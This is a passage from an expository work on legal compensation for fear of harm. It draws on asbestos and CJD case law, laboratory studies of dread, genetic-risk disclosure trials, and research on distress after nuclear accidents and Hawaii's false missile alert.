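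Some of the children, by then adults, sued because they had learned that they might develop the disease. Morland thought it natural for them to take a moment of dizziness or faintness for the first symptom. But he did not accept worry or distress as enough, and required each of them to prove a genuine psychiatric illness caused by learning of the risk. Six people succeeded. The Irish Times' *Up to £300,000 awarded to six with CJD risk* reported that 27 of the 2,000 had developed CJD and that at least 40 more claims might follow. Hansard (1998), the official record of Parliament, shows that a health minister in the House of Lords accepted the judgment in full.

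Those 27 cases were about 1.4% of the children treated. The size of the danger made little difference, since the men with plaques had a risk of about 5%, yet nearly all of them received nothing after the Lords ruled, because they were worried but not ill.

One of the men with plaques, Mr Grieves, had feared asbestos disease since his last years in the job, and he became clinically depressed when he learned about his plaques some thirty years later. Nobody doubted that his depression was damage, but he lost because his employer could not have foreseen it. An employer that knows nothing special about a worker may assume that he has ordinary fortitude. The Lords had no evidence that learning of plaques would make such a person clinically depressed, and one expert had called Grieves's condition "relatively unique".

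The requirement of ordinary fortitude deals with the problem of the nervous family, some of whose distress came from their own anxious disposition. An employer is not responsible for a reaction that only an unusually fearful person would have. But the tests are very hard to satisfy together. Most people's fear of cancer is easy to foresee, but it is not an illness. Fear severe enough to be an illness is usually an uncommon reaction, so a court may call it unforeseeable. The growth hormone claimants did meet both conditions.

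Grieves also relied on Page v Smith, a 1995 case in which a driver came through a car crash without physical injury, but the crash revived an old illness that left him unable to work. He won because physical injury was foreseeable, even though his illness was not. Grieves argued that asbestos disease was foreseeable in the same way. The Lords answered that the driver had reacted at once to a crash that had already happened, while Grieves had reacted thirty years later to news about his future. Fordham observes that the same courts accept a gap of more than forty years between breathing asbestos and developing mesothelioma. In the growth hormone litigation, the court had seen no logical reason to limit claims to shocks that came soon after the injections.

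### The family's chances in court

The family beside the shed would fail most of these tests.

| What the claimant must show | Where judges used it | Would the family pass? |
|---|---|---|
| Physical injury or disease | Buckley, Ayers, Rothwell | No, nobody was hurt |
| Physical impact or immediate danger of it | Buckley | Doubtful, since an explosion would have hurt them at once but none came close |
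| The feared harm is more likely than not | Potter | No, unless the crates were very unstable |
| The fear is genuine and serious | Ayers, for people already ill | Yes, but this would not be enough without an illness |
| A recognised psychiatric illness | Growth hormone cases, Rothwell | Only if a doctor diagnosed one |
| Such an illness was foreseeable in a person of ordinary fortitude | Rothwell | Only if ordinary parents might have become ill |

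The parents' fear was plainly genuine. Only the test in the fourth row concerns how serious the fear was without also requiring an illness. The first three concern the parents' bodies or the size of the danger.

### Reasons that have nothing to do with the claimant

Judges say openly that some of their reasons are not about harm. Baxter admitted that his test might deny payment to many people with genuine and reasonable fears. Breyer explains in his opinion that the common law sorts claimants into categories instead of examining case by case whether their distress is genuine. These categories reflect general policy concerns as well as the likelihood that the distress is real.

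One of these concerns is proof. A claimant can exaggerate her fear, and a jury may find it hard to tell. Breyer wondered how a jury could decide whether a strong reaction to a rise in the risk of death from 23% to 28% was reasonable and genuine. This is a real difficulty, but pain raises a similar one, and courts routinely award damages for pain, as they also do for fear of rabies.

The number of possible claimants matters more. Baxter pointed out that everyone is exposed to carcinogens, even in celery and coffee, so nearly everyone could sue. Breyer cited an estimate that 21 million Americans had been exposed to asbestos at work. The four people in California received an average of $200,000 each for their fear, and awarding the same to 21 million workers would cost $4.2 trillion. Between 1988 and 1993, a group of asbestos manufacturers paid an average of about $12,500 to settle claims from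 people injured by asbestos. Both judges worried that payments for fear would use up money needed by people who fell ill. Baxter added that insurers might withdraw cover, and that drug companies and doctors might hold back useful medicines if every later scare brought lawsuits from healthy patients.

These are good reasons not to award damages, but they don't show that the fear is slight. By Bentham's reckoning, fear in 21 million people is a greater harm than fear in four. Nozick's reasoning about general fear implies that a court strengthens the case for banning careless dumping when it turns away frightened claimants because there are too many of them. California's landfill rules already banned such dumping.

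A payment for risk alone is bound to be the wrong amount. Suppose that 100 men each have a 5% chance of a disease that would justify £100,000, and each receives £5,000 for the risk. If five fall ill, each of them is £95,000 short, and the other 95 have been paid for a disease they never get. Fordham rightly uses this as an argument against paying for risk. But it is not an argument against paying for fear, because each man has already suffered the fear by the time he sues, and how much he suffered does not depend on whether he later falls ill.

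Fordham excludes anxiety because fear ranges from vague unease to serious distress, with no obvious point at which a court should start to award damages. The Law Gazette's *Issue of principle* reports that, when the plaques case was in the Court of Appeal, Lord Phillips raised the related difficulty that a risk one person shrugs off may ruin another's life. Requiring a diagnosis lets judges use a line that doctors already draw, but it excludes people who suffer a great deal without being ill. Lady Justice Smith, who dissented, thought that most reasonable people would expect the men with plaques to receive something, and that justice to them should outweigh the policy arguments.

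Several of the Lords suggested that the men might sue for breach of their employment contracts, where a worker has to show that the employer broke its promise but does not have to prove damage. In 2009, the Scottish Parliament passed an act that made symptomless plaques grounds for a claim again. Insurers challenged the act and lost in 2011 in the UK Supreme Court, which had by then replaced the House of Lords as the country's highest court. A man worried by symptomless plaques can therefore sue for negligence in Scotland but not in England.

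## Laboratory and randomized studies of dread

Judges worry that a claimant can easily exaggerate her fear. Some experimenters avoid this problem by offering volunteers a choice between a strong electric shock now and a weaker one later. A volunteer who cared only about the shocks would take the weaker one. If she takes the stronger one, she has accepted extra pain to avoid the wait, and the amount she accepts is a rough measure of her dread.

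### Paying to shorten a wait

The method grew out of a survey that the economist George Loewenstein reported in *Anticipation and the Valuation of Delayed Consumption* (1987). He asked 30 undergraduates how much they would pay immediately to avoid a non-lethal 110-volt shock that would come either at once or after a delay of between three hours and ten years. On average they offered slightly more to avoid a shock a few hours or days away than an immediate one, and much more if it was a year or ten years away. Economists usually assume that people prefer to put off anything unpleasant, which would have led the students to offer less to avoid a more distant shock. The students did follow that pattern with money, offering less to avoid losing $1,000 in the future than to avoid losing it now.

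Loewenstein also asked 37 people for the least they would accept, paid immediately, to spend three hours cleaning 100 hamster cages. On average, they wanted $30 to do it within the next week and $37 to do it in a year's time. Only two asked for less when the job was a year away. The extra $7 seems to be compensation for a year of dreading the job, although some people may have been unsure how busy they would be by then.

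Nobody in these surveys received a shock or cleaned a cage, but Berns and colleagues gave volunteers real shocks in a brain scanner. *Neurobiological substrates of dread* (2006) reports that some people dreaded the shock so much that they chose a higher voltage over waiting. Even when there was no choice to make, activity in part of the brain network that responds to pain rose at a different rate in these extreme dreaders than in mild dreaders as they waited. This makes it less likely that the extreme dreaders were following some rule such as "always get it over with" while feeling nothing unusual.

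Story and colleagues' experiment, in which volunteers weighed the number of shocks against the delay, shows how much people differ. Of the 35 volunteers, two said that the shocks did not bother them, and eight always took the sooner shocks, however many there were. The researchers sorted the other 25 by their choices:

| Pattern of choices | Volunteers |
|---|---|
| Leaned towards sooner shocks | 12 |
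| No clear preference about timing | 7 |
| Leaned towards later shocks | 4 |
| Preferred sooner shocks over short delays, but later ones over long delays | 2 |

In a second experiment, Story and colleagues asked 30 people to imagine a painful 15-minute dental appointment, either today or up to 237 days away. The researchers told them the timing would make no difference to their teeth. Half leaned towards the sooner appointment even when it would hurt more, three leaned towards the later one, and twelve had no clear preference.

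The wording also affected volunteers' choices. They chose the sooner shocks 74% of the time when the researchers described the real shocks as an increase from a lower number, and 67% of the time when the researchers described them as a reduction from a higher one.

### A simple model of dread

Suppose a pain of size s arrives after T periods of waiting, and each period adds dread equal to a fraction a of the pain. The total cost is

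s + a × s × T

If s is 10, a is 0.1 and T is 10, dread adds 1 per period, bringing the total to 20. A person with these values would prefer any immediate pain smaller than 20 to a pain of 10 after the wait.

This version cannot be right for long waits. Story and colleagues point out that if dread accumulates at a steady rate, even a minor pain becomes unbearable when it is far enough away. With a wait of 1,000 periods, the total harm from the pain of 10 would be 1,010.

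Discounting, which means giving less weight to things that are further off, solves this problem. Suppose a person discounts pain by 5% per period, so that a pain of 10 due in ten periods counts as about 6. Suppose also that her dread follows the same pattern, so that it is faint while the pain is distant and grows as the pain approaches. Writing d for 0.95, the total is

s × d^T + a × s × (d + d² + … + d^T)

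The ten periods of dread now add 7.6, for a total of 13.6. The total never rises above 19, however long the wait, because the earliest periods of a long wait add almost nothing.

She may also care less today about dread that she will not feel until later. If she discounts that dread at the same 5%, the total becomes

d^T × s × (1 + a × T)

| Periods of waiting | Steady dread, no discounting | Dread that grows as the pain nears | Growing dread that she also discounts |
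|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 10 | 20 | 13.6 | 12.0 |
| 30 | 40 | 17.1 | 8.6 |
| 100 | 110 | 18.9 | 0.7 |

In the last column, she would rather have the pain now than in ten periods, but would rather have it in thirty periods than now. Loewenstein sees this pattern in people who put off the dentist as long as they can, then ask for the first available appointment once a reminder card arrives. The two volunteers whose preferences reversed behaved similarly.

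In both of Story and colleagues' experiments, the middle version best fitted the choices of the group as a whole. The preference for getting real shocks sooner strengthened as the delay grew from short to medium, then stayed about the same. The preference for having an imagined dental appointment sooner was still strengthening between delays of about a month and several months. The delay at which dread levels off therefore seems to depend on the situation, and the shock experiment can't be used to calculate how dread would develop over a year.

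### Shocks that may not come

The model assumes that the pain will certainly come, so it leaves out the unpleasantness of not knowing whether it will.

de Berker, Rutledge and colleagues (2016), in *Computations of uncertainty mediate acute stress responses in humans*, had volunteers learn by experience how likely each of several images was to lead to a shock. The volunteers' ratings of their own stress, the size of their pupils and the sweat on their skin all followed what the researchers call irreducible uncertainty, which remains even for someone who knows the odds exactly. It is greatest when a shock is as likely as not. A common way to measure it is p × (1 − p), where p is the chance of a shock. This gives 0.25 for an even chance and 0.09 for a 90% chance, although the second person should expect more pain. Huang, Shang and colleagues (2017), in *Dread of uncertain pain*, also found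 that signals followed by a shock half the time made people very anxious.

If stress always followed this measure, tiny risks would hardly trouble anyone, since a 1% chance of a shock gives 0.0099, about a twenty-fifth of the figure for an even chance. But de Berker and colleagues' volunteers learned the odds through repeated shocks, whereas people who live near a chemical plant usually learn them from a letter. Other experiments suggest that people respond very differently to written odds.

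### Small chances of vivid outcomes

Rottenstreich and Hsee (2001), in *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, argue that people are less sensitive to differences in probability when an outcome stirs their emotions. Sunstein and Zeckhauser (2010), in *Dreadful Possibilities, Neglected Probabilities*, describe one of Rottenstreich and Hsee's experiments, in which participants imagined a study that carried some chance of a short, painful but harmless electric shock and said how much they would pay to avoid it. The median was $7 for a 1% chance and $10 for a 99% chance. If the amounts had been proportional to the chance, $10 at 99% would have meant about 10 cents at 1%. When the threat was a $20 penalty, participants would pay 18 times as much at 99% as at 1%.

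Another of Rottenstreich and Hsee's experiments offered 40 people an imagined choice between $50 and a kiss from a favourite film star. Only 35% chose the kiss when both were certain, but 70% chose it when each had a 1% chance. Klein and colleagues (2018) asked 7,218 people the same question in *Many Labs 2*, a project that repeated well-known psychology experiments on a large scale. They found a small difference in the opposite direction, with 51% choosing the kiss when it was certain and 47% when it was unlikely. FORRT's *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists no other attempt to repeat the work, so it has no replication result for the shock experiment.

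Two further experiments by Sunstein and Zeckhauser are consistent with the shock result. In *Overreaction to Fearsome Risks* (2011), people demanded the same payment to face a painful shock whether its chance was 1% or 100%. In their study of arsenic in drinking water, an emotional description of cancer raised what students would pay, but this is weaker evidence. The groups whose sizes they give had only 13 to 19 students each, and they say one version was too small for firm conclusions.

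*The Affect Gap in Risky Choice* (Pachur, Hertwig and Wolkewitz, 2014) provides the best support. It compared each person's emotional choices with their choices about money. In one of its three studies, 40 students in Basel first said how much extra they would pay for a medicine without a particular side effect. They then chose between medicines that carried different chances of side effects, and between lotteries with the same chances of losing the sums they had named.

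Suppose a student would pay 20 francs to avoid a fever and 25 to avoid insomnia. One medicine has a 15% chance of causing fever and the other a 10% chance of causing insomnia. The expected costs are 3 francs and 2.50 francs, so a student who weighs the odds should risk the insomnia, while one who looks only at which side effect is worse will risk the fever. On problems where the options differed in expected cost, the students picked the better one 61% of the time in the lotteries but only 49% with medicines. In a later study, the researchers tracked what information people looked at and found that people gave less attention to the probabilities when the outcomes were side effects.

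People also respond weakly to probability when outcomes are not frightening. Sunstein (2002) reviews surveys in which people offered similar premiums to insure against risks of 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10 million. Most people have no sense of how these numbers differ. Fear seems to make this weakness worse, but that does not mean frightened people ignore the odds altogether.

These experiments mostly record what people would pay or choose, and someone who offers $7 to avoid a 1% chance of a shock may not be 70% as frightened as someone who offers $10 to avoid a 99% chance. Even so, a regulator should not expect a filter that halves a danger to halve the worry. Reassurance may even increase worry. Sunstein cites studies in which discussing a very unlikely danger raised people's concern, even when most of the discussion was apparently trustworthy assurance that the danger was unlikely.

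### Fear of one part of a deal

Nozick thought that people can welcome a deal as a whole and still fear one part of it. The cage-cleaning survey is consistent with this, since people named the lowest payment that would make the job worth doing and asked for more if they would have to wait to do it. Volunteers in shock experiments have also agreed to take part and can usually leave, yet many accept extra pain to shorten the wait.

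The experiments also support his contrast between the broken arm and the borrowed car. Loewenstein's students offered more to avoid a shock the longer it was delayed, but delay did not raise what they offered to avoid losing money. Rottenstreich and Hsee's participants were much more sensitive to the odds of a fine than to the odds of a shock. The prospect of bodily pain seems to produce a kind of apprehension that the prospect of an equivalent loss of property does not.

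Pachur and colleagues come close to measuring the gap. Their students rated, from 1 to 10, how upset they would be by each side effect and by losing the sum they had offered to avoid it. For all twelve side effects, the average rating was higher for the side effect than for the money. Memory loss, for example, scored 9.5 and the matching sum 7.5. But the German word they used for "upset" is closer to annoyance than to fear. The median student offered only 50 francs to avoid memory loss, and few people would accept that sum to lose their memory. Full compensation, in Nozick's sense, may be far more than a student can spare to prevent a harm.

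None of these researchers tested Nozick's claim directly. To do so, they would have to promise participants full compensation for a possible injury, make sure the participants believed the promise, and measure their fear while they waited.

### Telling people their genetic risk

Randomized trials of genetic testing come closer to the family's situation, because the bad news concerns a real disease and people live with the news for months. The best known are the REVEAL trials, whose volunteers had a close relative with Alzheimer's disease but no symptoms. Researchers tested them for ε4, a variant of the APOE gene that raises the risk of the disease.

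In the first trial, whose main results on distress appeared in 2009, researchers randomly assigned people to two groups. *Psychological, behavioral and social effects of disclosing Alzheimer’s disease biomarkers*, a review of such studies, reports that one group learned their gene variant and received a lifetime risk estimate that took it into account, while the other received an estimate based only on family history, sex and age. Most studies in the review followed people up after six weeks, six months and a year.

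*CONNECT4 APOE*, the report of a newer trial, summarizes the REVEAL trials as showing that disclosure generally caused no clinically significant psychological harm. But people who learned that they carried ε4 reported more distress about the test than people who learned that they did not. An average over everyone tested can hide this difference. For example, if anxiety scores rose by 3 points in 40 carriers and fell by 2 points in 60 non-carriers, the average would not change.

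"Clinically significant" is also a high threshold, rather like the English courts' requirement of a recognised psychiatric illness. A carrier who thinks about dementia every time she loses her keys may fall well below it and still be worse off for knowing. She may also be glad to know, because she can plan.

People in the comparison group also had a relative with Alzheimer's and received an estimate of their risk, so the trial measured the effect of adding a genetic result to a risk that all participants already knew about. It did not compare people who knew they were at risk with people who did not, which is how the two versions of the family beside the shed differ.

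The volunteers were also likely to cope well, because they had chosen to learn their genetic risk and received counselling. *Associations between self-referral and health behavior responses to genetic risk information* reports that the second and third trials excluded anyone with a high score for anxiety or depression. The review *Dementia risk communication* warns that results from such motivated volunteers may not apply to the general public. Nobody's negligence had caused the volunteers' genetic risk, so they had no one to be angry with.

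Newer trials mostly study how to deliver APOE results, because doctors now test for APOE before prescribing some Alzheimer's drugs. The CONNECT4 trial, which Bradbury, Egleston and colleagues (2025) outlined in an earlier summary, compared telephone and video calls for giving results to healthy people aged 60 to 75 at 20 American sites. Since everyone learned their result, the trial can show which method is easier on people, but not how they would have felt if nobody had told them.

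### From volunteers to neighbours

Dread in the laboratory could be stronger or weaker than dread outside it. A person strapped to a shock machine has little else to think about, whereas the parents had jobs, meals and homework to distract them. But people who are terrified of shocks rarely volunteer for them, and those who do can stop the experiment, while the family had no way to end the year of risk from their neighbour. The parents also had no date to wait for, so T, the duration of dread in the model, cannot be assigned a value for them.

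A deeper problem is that the method detects dread only when people want to bring the bad event forward. In Loewenstein's model, people are most likely to do this with brief pains that are easy to imagine. He predicts that they will always put off lasting losses, such as the loss of a leg, because having the loss sooner means living with it for longer. The parents in the shed example feared that kind of loss. They would have wanted to delay an explosion for as long as possible, so an economist who looked only at their choices would find no sign of dread, even if they dreaded it every night.

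## Communities told they were in danger

Volunteers in a shock experiment go home the same day, so to learn how people feel after months or years beside a danger like the shed, researchers have to study people who have lived with one. The people they have studied most closely lived near Three Mile Island, a nuclear power plant outside Harrisburg, Pennsylvania. On 28 March 1979, one of its two reactors partly melted down, and about 144,000 people living within 15 miles left home for about a week.

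People living near Three Mile Island had much less to fear from the accident than they thought. The average dose of radiation to someone living within five miles of the plant was about a tenth of a year's natural background radiation, and probably less. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, chaired by the mathematician John Kemeny, concluded that the release would have a negligible effect on physical health and that the major health effect was mental stress.

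### Pennsylvania in the first six months

Several local researchers began surveying residents during or soon after the accident, mostly at their own expense, and the commission set up a task group to extend their work. *Technical Staff Analysis Report on Behavioral Effects* (Dohrenwend, Dohrenwend and colleagues, 1979) describes the resulting surveys of about 2,500 people. The surveys covered heads of household within 20 miles of the plant, mothers of preschool children, teenagers, and the plant's workers. The mothers were compared with a group in Wilkes-Barre, about 90 miles away, and the workers with workers at Peach Bottom, a nuclear plant about 40 miles away.

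The main measure was demoralization, a broad mixture of anxiety, depression and similar symptoms. To decide which scores were unusually high, the task group also interviewed clients of community mental health centres, most of whom had chronic mental disorders. It estimated that about 15% of household heads would score that high in ordinary times and that about 25% did immediately after the accident, so the accident had severely demoralized about one in ten. If half of the 744,000 people within 20 miles were heads of household, that would be about 37,000 people.

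The most demoralized people lived within five miles of the plant or had preschool children in the family. Officials had advised pregnant women and families with young children to leave, so these parents had been told that their children were in particular danger. By July, most residents felt much more confident about their health, and the task group concluded that the demoralization had passed quickly in everyone except the workers.

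The figure for the worst weeks is rough because it depends on postal surveys that reached only 50 household heads in April and 54 in May, compared with 380 in the telephone survey that began in July. The 15% is also an estimate, because nobody had measured demoralization in the area before the accident.

Teenagers whose families left the area were more distressed than those whose families stayed. Leaving may have frightened them, but the most frightened parents were probably also the most likely to leave, and their children would have noticed the fear.

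### How long the distress lasted

Later studies disputed the finding that the distress was brief. In *Psychological Effects of Radiation Catastrophes* (1998), the psychiatric epidemiologist Evelyn Bromet lists several, including a three-year follow-up of 254 residents who had taken part in the task group's research. She also ran one of the longest studies. She followed women who lived within ten miles of the plant and had given birth in the 15 months before the accident, and compared them with similar mothers near a nuclear site in Beaver County, western Pennsylvania.

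Mental health professionals interviewed the mothers nine or ten months after the accident and again around its first anniversary. Before the accident, the two groups had similar rates of clinical depression and anxiety. In the year after it, the rates were significantly higher near Three Mile Island, and most episodes began in the first two months. Milder symptoms remained elevated in interviews up to 1982. By 1989, after two more questionnaires, Bromet and a colleague found that about 35% of the mothers had been highly distressed throughout the ten years.

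Not all of that 35% is due to the accident, because some mothers of young children are distressed for years wherever they live. The comparison group, women in western Pennsylvania, is of limited use over such a long period. *Mental Health Consequences of the Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, and Fukushima* (Oe, Takebayashi and colleagues, 2021), a review of 35 long-term studies, reports that these women also became more distressed when their husbands lost their jobs. A narrowing gap between the two groups could therefore mean that the exposed group was recovering or that the comparison group was getting worse.

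In 1980, the psychologist Andrew Baum gave 44 people who lived within five miles of the plant a symptom checklist and two measures that are harder to exaggerate, a proofreading task and a urine test for stress hormones. They did worse on all three than a similar group in Frederick, Maryland. But *Proceedings of the Workshop on Psychological Stress Associated With the Proposed Restart* (Walker, Fraize and colleagues, 1982) records that the effects were mild. Hormone levels were generally at the high end of the normal range, and the residents proofread about as well as college students who had just sat through half an hour of noise. Bromet reports that the residents still had more symptoms, higher blood pressure and higher stress hormone levels up to six years after the accident.

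Baum later added people who lived near a coal-fired power station and people who lived near an undamaged nuclear plant in New Jersey. Neither group differed from the people in Frederick. Living near a reactor does not seem to have been stressful in itself, at least before an accident.

Peter Houts, who surveyed residents by telephone, found a faster recovery. In January 1980, people near the plant still reported more symptoms, such as sleeplessness and stomach pain, than people farther away. By October, 18 months after the accident, they reported no more symptoms than people who lived 40 to 55 miles away, but were still more likely to blame the accident for their symptoms. A sleepless night may be worse for someone who takes it as a sign of radiation, and a count of sleepless nights would not show this.

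Some of the disagreement comes from how researchers asked about symptoms. In January 1980, Houts asked residents whether they had had each symptom at all in the past two weeks, and found a difference between people near the plant and people farther away. He found no difference on a standard scale that counted only symptoms people had often. A third researcher, Dennis Mileti, found no significant effect on suicides or psychiatric admissions in public records. He did find signs of a brief rise in minor indicators such as alcohol consumption, which he compared to the stress of a major holiday. Mileti wrote his report for lawyers representing the plant's owners, but Houts also found no significant increase in people's use of health care.

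Together, the studies suggest that most people within 20 miles of the plant felt much better within a year and a half, but a minority, especially mothers and people within a few miles, had symptoms for years. A survey of the whole area could easily miss that minority, and Houts warned that his own survey would not show effects on small, vulnerable groups.

### Krypton and the restart

In the summer of 1980, the plant's operators released radioactive krypton gas from the damaged reactor building. Baum interviewed his two groups shortly before the release, during it, a few days after it ended and six weeks later. Before the release, the residents near the plant were more stressed than those in Frederick, and the gap began to shrink once the release started. This pattern resembles dread in laboratory experiments, where waiting for a shock can be worse than the shock itself.

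The experts at the 1982 workshop had another explanation. Officials, journalists and scientific authorities had all agreed that the release was necessary and would not hurt anyone, whereas experts had contradicted one another during the accident. Baum's results are consistent with either explanation, because he had no comparison group that heard conflicting advice about the krypton. The residents' sense of threat and their mistrust also remained high, though neither was closely related to the other measures of stress.

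After the accident at Three Mile Island, the plant's undamaged reactor stayed shut down for six and a half years. A residents' group argued that restarting it would cause psychological stress, and that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission should take this into account. The group won in an appeals court but lost in the U.S. Supreme Court. *Mental health effects of the Three Mile Island nuclear reactor restart* followed mothers of young children before and after the restart and found that their symptoms rose above earlier levels. Symptoms tended to be highest among mothers who had been depressed or anxious after the accident and those who already believed that they were personally at risk.

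The researchers recorded these beliefs before the restart, so the result is good evidence that believing oneself in danger leads to distress. Measuring both on the same day would not rule out the reverse, since a depressed person may see more danger. Oe and colleagues describe another study, which found no rise in residents' physical complaints between one month before the restart and two months after it. But anyone who dreaded the restart was probably already feeling worse a month before it, so the comparison may have missed the effect.

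### Chernobyl and Fukushima

The explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear plant in Soviet Ukraine on 26 April 1986 killed some of the first emergency workers, and many exposed children developed thyroid cancer. The authorities moved about 300,000 people out of their homes. Even so, the Chernobyl Forum's *Chernobyl's Legacy* (2005), a report by United Nations agencies and the three most affected countries, judged the effect on mental health to be the largest public health problem the accident created, according to WHO's summary, *Chernobyl*. In Japan, an earthquake and tsunami on 11 March 2011 led to explosions at the Fukushima Daiichi plant, and about 165,000 people had to leave their homes. Bromet (2014), citing the United Nations' scientific committee on radiation, UNSCEAR, writes in *Emotional Consequences of Nuclear Power Plant Accidents* that mental health was again emerging as the major health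 issue.

| People studied | What researchers measured | Exposed group | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household heads near Three Mile Island, just after the accident | Severe demoralization | About 25% | About 15% (estimated) |
| Women in a contaminated Russian village, 7 years after Chernobyl | High score on a distress questionnaire | 48% | 34% |
| Adults in Gomel, Belarus, 6.5 years after Chernobyl | High score on a distress questionnaire | 74.5% | 56.5% |
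| A smaller sample of the same adults | Any psychiatric disorder, diagnosed in an interview | 35.8% | 37.1% |
| Mothers evacuated to Kiev, 19 years after Chernobyl | Major depression in the past year | 29.1% | 18.8% |
| People evacuated after Fukushima | Psychological distress | 14.6% | 3% |

The Chernobyl figures come from Bromet, Havenaar and Guey (2011), *A 25 Year Retrospective Review of the Psychological Consequences*, and the Fukushima figures from TradeArabia's *Mental health suffers most in major nuclear accidents*, a news report on a review in The Lancet. Most of the gaps are between 10 and 18 percentage points. The exception is psychiatrists' diagnoses, which were no more common among exposed adults in Gomel than among people in Tver, a Russian city far from the accident. A court that required a recognised psychiatric illness, as the English courts do, would have found little to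 compensate in Gomel, although far more people were distressed there than in Tver.

Fear of radiation explains only part of these gaps. Evacuees also lost their homes and communities, and had to start again among people who avoided them. Bromet and colleagues write that the stresses of Chernobyl, which include the collapse of the Soviet Union in 1991, are "all but impossible to untangle". Japan's Ministry of the Environment's *Psychological Effects* (2013) also attributes the distress after Chernobyl to several causes, including the social and economic instability of those years.

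Some comparisons come closer to isolating the effect of fear. The women in the contaminated Russian village had not been evacuated, and their comparison group lived nearby in the same collapsing economy. The village's women were still more distressed, by 14 points, but the village's men were not. The evacuated mothers in Kiev had also lost their homes, but Bromet and colleagues conclude that the major factor behind these mothers' greater distress was fear for their own and their children's health. The mothers were distressed 19 years later, although their children did as well as their classmates on tests of intelligence and memory and had no more psychological symptoms.

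The comparison is even more complicated in Fukushima because, as *Severe Psychological Distress of Evacuees in Evacuation Zone* points out, people there went through an earthquake, a tsunami and a nuclear accident together. Oe and colleagues report that three years after the disaster, there were many more disaster-related suicides in Fukushima prefecture than in prefectures the tsunami had damaged more severely. The difference suggests that the nuclear accident did harm of its own, but does not show how much of that harm came from fear and how much from the long evacuation.

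Tsutsui, Ujiie and colleagues (2020), in *Five-year post-disaster mental changes*, avoid part of the problem by studying families who still lived in parts of the prefecture with low contamination. They surveyed 18,741 mothers between 2011 and 2015 and found that symptoms of depression, stress and trauma were highest in 2011 and then declined. *Postpartum Mental Health of Mothers in Fukushima* reports a similar decline in depression among women who gave birth in the prefecture from 2011 on. In surveys four years after childbirth, however, anxiety about radiation was more common among women who gave birth just after the accident than among those who gave birth three years later. Few of the Fukushima studies have a comparison group, so it is hard to tell when, or whether, these women's mental health returned to normal.

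Other people's fear also harmed the evacuees. Some people in Japan believe that women exposed to radiation should not marry or have children, and many evacuees hid where they came from after moving to another prefecture. People in Kiev, including some doctors, were afraid that Chernobyl evacuees would contaminate them. A woman who keeps her home town secret may feel shame and loneliness without being afraid of radiation. Her distress would not count as fear in a lawsuit against the plant, but it would not have happened without other people's fear.

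The authorities made the psychological harm of Chernobyl worse. The Soviet government first tried to hide the accident, so people had reason to doubt its later reassurances. Officials then classed the affected population as "sufferers", and the Chernobyl Forum thought that this label encouraged people to see themselves as invalids with no control over their future. Doctors blamed radiation for illnesses without scientific evidence, so a mother who went to a clinic for reassurance might come home more frightened. After Fukushima, local survey staff telephoned people whose answers suggested that they were at risk, and counselled more than 30,000 of them over eight years. This was probably kinder, but without a comparison group nobody can say how much it helped.

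### Thirty-eight minutes in Hawaii

Residents of Hawaii had a much shorter scare over a danger that did not exist. At 8:07 a.m. on 13 January 2018, an employee of the state's emergency agency sent out a real alert during a drill. It told people by phone, television and radio to take shelter from an incoming ballistic missile, and added that it was not a drill (Warren 2019, *Hawaiian tweeters displayed heightened anxiety for days after false missile alert*). The retraction came 38 minutes later, at 8:45 (Murthy, Krishna and colleagues 2019, *Public Health Emergency Risk Communication and Social Media Reactions*).

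The psychologists Nickolas Jones and Roxane Cohen Silver analysed more than a million tweets by thousands of people who probably lived in Hawaii. The fear and anxiety people expressed during the false missile alert lingered for days after officials said there was no missile, according to the University of California, Irvine's *Tweets show lingering fear after Hawaii's false missile alert*. Nobody had lost a home, breathed in anything dangerous or moved to a hostile city, so these causes cannot explain the lingering fear, as they might after the nuclear accidents.

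Tweets show what people wrote, which may differ from how they felt. A frightened person may post a joke, or post nothing because she is sheltering with her children. But people tweet without being asked, whereas a survey question may remind them of a worry they had forgotten.

The anxiety may have outlasted the alert for two reasons. Terror may take days to wear off, as it can after a near miss on the road. The alert may also have made people think about real dangers, since the warning system had just failed and officials could not promise that no missile would ever come. Either way, an early and complete correction did not undo the harm. The imaginary television station's false flood warning might likewise have troubled some viewers long after it was corrected.

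### Getting used to a danger

Nozick wondered whether people could get used to living with random assaults. The nuclear accidents are an imperfect test, because each was a single event whose physical danger fell over time, whereas the assaults he imagined would continue. Still, the accidents suggest that most people, but not all, adjust.

Among the studies Oe and colleagues reviewed, those that surveyed people at least three times found that more than half of participants had few symptoms or scored below the threshold for concern. Of the 24 studies that repeated the same measure, eight found improvement, two found worsening, four had mixed results and ten found no change. A finding of no change could cover both people who were never much distressed and people who never recovered. Many of these studies also had a high risk of bias because participants rated their own symptoms and knew they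 had been near an accident.

The workers at Three Mile Island seem to have adjusted eventually. Six months after the accident, about half of them thought it had endangered their health, and they were more demoralized than workers at the Peach Bottom nuclear plant. *Correlates of mental health in nuclear and coal-fired power plant workers* (1983) compared 104 Three Mile Island workers with workers at another nuclear plant and two coal-fired plants, and found that the coal workers had somewhat more symptoms than the nuclear workers. Familiarity with radiation may have helped the nuclear workers cope, but those who could not bear working at Three Mile Island may also have left before the study.

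Mothers of young children remained distressed more consistently than any other group. In Bromet's study, a history of depression or anxiety before the accident was the strongest predictor of trouble after it. This raises the problem of the nervous family again, because the plant's owners caused the accident but not the mothers' earlier illnesses. Bromet also hypothesizes that the milder the disaster, the more the outcome depends on the person. If she is right, claims for fear will be hardest to judge where the physical danger was slight.

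The evidence on what helps is less consistent. Fleming, Baum and colleagues (1982), in *Mediating influences of social support on stress at Three Mile Island*, found that residents with more social support had fewer psychological symptoms, but Bromet found that support did not protect the mothers in her study. Houts found that people who did something about their concerns were more anxious at the start and tended to stay more anxious, perhaps because anxious people are more likely to act. *Control and intrusive memories as possible determinants of chronic stress* links lasting stress near the plant to feeling a loss of control and to frequent unwanted memories of the accident. Someone who campaigns against a reactor for years and fails to close it could easily experience both.

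Nozick had in mind people who grew up with the danger, and studies of children from Chernobyl have produced conflicting results about their mental health. Researchers in Kiev examined about 300 who had been evacuated as infants or before birth, at the ages of 11 and 19, and found no more depression or anxiety than in their classmates. The evacuees thought their health was worse, but physical examinations and blood tests showed no significant difference. Another Kiev study, with fewer children, found psychiatric disorders in 71% of those exposed before birth and 34% of their classmates.

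In 1980s surveys, many schoolchildren said they worried about nuclear war. Their answers are hard to compare with the accident studies because the threat was worldwide, so there was no unexposed group like the one in Wilkes-Barre. Questions about nuclear war can also bring it to mind for children who rarely think about it.

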